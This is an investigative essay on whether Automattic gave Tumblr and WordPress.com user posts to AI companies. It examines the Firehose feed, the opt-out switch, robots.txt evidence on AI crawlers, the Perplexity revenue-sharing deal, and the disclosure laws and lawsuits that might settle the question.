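Few site owners are likely to have known about the feed. Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, was shocked that Jetpack sites were included automatically. Heer's *Automattic Is Doing Some Weird Stuff With Users’ Public Data* (2024) cites the plugin's installation page for a figure of more than five million users. Apart from official documentation and privacy policies, Heer found little about the feature beyond a 2013 news article, a Reddit comment and some marketing specialists who recommended it for search rankings.

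Winstead thought the arrangement let everyone involved "launder their responsibility". The WordPress project does not sell data, Winstead told 404 Media, but it encourages people to install Jetpack, the plugin that feeds the Firehose. The project's denial that it was selling content for AI training was therefore accurate, but it offered limited reassurance to site owners who used Jetpack.

404 Media judged that the Firehose was probably distinct from the OpenAI and Midjourney deals, partly because the feed could include Jetpack sites, which Automattic had excluded from the deals. That argument is not very strong, because if Jetpack posts were in a separate feed, Automattic could have sold an AI company the WordPress.com feed alone.

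Gage's post gives a better reason. Tumblr's staff had queried a database for ten years of old posts, while the Firehose delivered new posts as they appeared. A company that subscribed in 2024 would not have received a drawing posted in 2014, unless it also bought an archive from someone who had been saving the feed.

The opt-out may have covered both the Firehose and the deals with OpenAI and Midjourney. Lireo quoted the text beside the WordPress.com switch, which referred to a "licensed network" of partners, some of which trained AI models. "Network" fits the Firehose's customers better than two AI companies whose deals were still being finalised. If Automattic meant those customers, some of them were already training AI models, whether or not OpenAI and Midjourney had received anything. That would also support the idea that Spittle's "existing partners" were Firehose customers.

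After 404 Media published its article, Automattic told the outlet it was phasing out ("deprecating") the Firehose. SocialGist would stop being a customer that month, and the remaining customers would leave over the following months. A spokesperson said both changes were "already in motion for different reasons" and that Automattic had been phasing out the old feed for several months.

This is hard to reconcile with the developer page. Automattic had rewritten that page for AI customers the previous September and had not yet updated it to mention the closure. Both accounts could be true if Automattic changed its mind in late 2023. Closing the feed stops new deliveries but does not remove posts that SocialGist and its customers already have.

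### Checking the claim about blocked crawlers

Outsiders could test Automattic's statement that it blocked major AI crawlers by default, since anyone can read a site's robots.txt file. Heer did so within about a week. Tumblr used its file to ask AI crawlers by name to stay away, as the New York Times did. For WordPress.com, Heer used a search engine to find blogs with "2024" in their addresses and opened the files of several at random. These files were short and automatically generated, and Heer found none that named AI crawlers.

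Heer did not say how many blogs the search covered, and it included only addresses ending in wordpress.com, so it missed customers who use their own domain names. But robots.txt files on a hosting service usually come from a template, so even a small sample would probably have included the AI entries if they had been standard.

The WP Minute's *Platforms vs Creators* also supports this. A newsletter writer with a $300-a-year WordPress.com site switched on "Prevent third-party sharing" and then saw AI crawlers named in the site's robots.txt file. If Heer's sample was typical, WordPress.com named AI crawlers only for blogs that had opted out. This would explain what the switch changed, since WordPress.com supposedly blocked those crawlers by default.

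Automattic could instead have been blocking crawlers at its servers, which leaves no trace in robots.txt. When jeherve, in *Reading Settings*, asked the WordPress project to add an AI-crawler option to its free software, another contributor replied that the most effective method was to block crawlers by IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. The software cannot do this reliably, because other systems often serve saved copies of a page without running WordPress. Automattic runs WordPress.com's servers, so it does not have that problem.

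Robots.txt alone is a poor guide to which crawlers a site blocks, because blocking at the server is common. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites as an ordinary Chrome browser and then under the names of two crawlers from the AI company Anthropic. They counted a site as blocking if it served the browser but refused the crawlers, and found 1,433 such sites, or 14 percent. Only 35 of those also named the two crawlers in robots.txt. Heer read the robots.txt files but did not run a test like this, so the check cannot rule out a block at WordPress.com's servers.

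Such a block is unlikely, though, because Automattic said it relied on "respectable companies" to follow its settings. The claim therefore holds up for Tumblr if "block" means asking crawlers to stay away, but the evidence is against it for WordPress.com.

Larger studies suggest how much the default matters. Liu and colleagues also looked at 1,182 artists' websites, most of them on eight hosting services. Carbonmade, a portfolio host, blocked two AI crawlers on every customer's site. Squarespace customers had to press a button to block AI crawlers, and only 17 percent of the 293 artists who used the service had done so. In a separate survey, 75 percent of the artists who had just learned about robots.txt said they would probably use it.

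Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, found an even wider gap among 3.4 million websites in five European countries. When a platform turned on the AI opt-out by default, 60 to 95 percent of its sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1 percent when owners had to turn it on themselves.

Neither study gives figures for WordPress.com or Tumblr, and the publicity in February 2024 may have led more of their users to opt out. But if opt-out rates were close to those in the studies, almost all of the public archive remained available to Automattic's partners.

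### Whether the deals went ahead

A site's robots.txt file can also hint at a licensing deal, because some publishers stop restricting an AI company's crawler once the company pays them. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on OpenAI's GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers with announced OpenAI deals, such as Condé Nast. Tumblr had said it would make an exception for its partners' crawlers, so the removal of GPTBot from Tumblr's file would suggest a deal with OpenAI.

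A change to robots.txt that allowed OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, would only suggest a deal. The publisher Future removed its restrictions on GPTBot from more than ten sites in May 2024, and three months later its chief executive said it had no partnership with OpenAI. Automattic could also have delivered posts as a database export without changing robots.txt, since the recipient wouldn't need to crawl the site. Checking robots.txt is even less useful for Midjourney, which has no crawler among the 24 AI crawler names that Liu and colleagues tracked.

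Automattic joined a public programme with a different AI company that July. Nieman Lab reported that it was among the first six partners in the Publishers' Program run by Perplexity, an AI search engine. Perplexity planned to show sponsored follow-up questions beneath its answers and share the advertising revenue with the publishers whose work it had used. WordPress.com took part but Tumblr did not, according to a report in The Verge quoted in *Perplexity is cutting checks to publishers following plagiarism accusations*, a post on Ben Werdmuller's blog. The post added that Automattic would share the revenue with customers of its hosted WordPress service.

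Search Engine Land quoted Mullenweg calling the terms "a much better revenue split than Google, which is zero". Perplexity said that it did not train its language model on publishers' writing. The agreement therefore addressed two of the complaints from February, about secrecy and payment, and avoided the dispute over training. It does not show what happened to the earlier deals. Automattic may have licensed the same posts to several companies, or turned to revenue sharing because a training deal had fallen through.

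404 Media's later reporting does not settle whether the data went out or the deals collapsed, either. Its page of Automattic stories lists three after the Firehose article, with headlines about staff buyouts, watermarks to catch leaks, and a trademark dispute. According to one headline, Mullenweg threatened to fire employees who spoke to the press, so any employee who knew what had happened had a strong reason to keep quiet.

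Disclosure laws are another possible source of evidence. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed any of them. But the summary only has to be "high-level", so a developer might try to satisfy the law with a phrase such as "data licensed from third parties".

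The European Union's AI Act also requires companies that develop general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. On the official template, developers must state whether they licensed content from rights holders and what type of content, but they don't have to name the rights holders. They must also list the web domains from which they crawled the most content. If Tumblr's domain appeared on that list, it would show that a crawler had collected Tumblr posts, which could have happened without a deal.

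A summary that named Automattic as a supplier would be strong evidence that the company had delivered user posts. Automattic's absence from even a thorough summary would prove little, because OpenAI or Midjourney could have received the posts and never trained on them, or bought them from a reseller and named the reseller instead.

Lawsuits can force a company to disclose more detail. Artists sued Midjourney over its training data in January 2023, and Disney and Universal sued it in 2025. Plaintiffs can demand internal records, which might identify Midjourney's suppliers. But courts often keep those records confidential, and plaintiffs usually write their complaints before seeing any.

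The clearest evidence of a delivery would be material that Tumblr's staff gathered by mistake, such as unanswered asks. If one of the illustrator's public drawings turned up in Midjourney's training data, it could have come from a crawler, SocialGist or a fan's reblog. An unanswered ask would almost certainly have come from Tumblr's database, unless the sender had also posted it somewhere else. Finding one would probably require access to the training data, because language models seldom repeat word for word a message that appears only once in their training data, and Midjourney's models produce pictures, not text.
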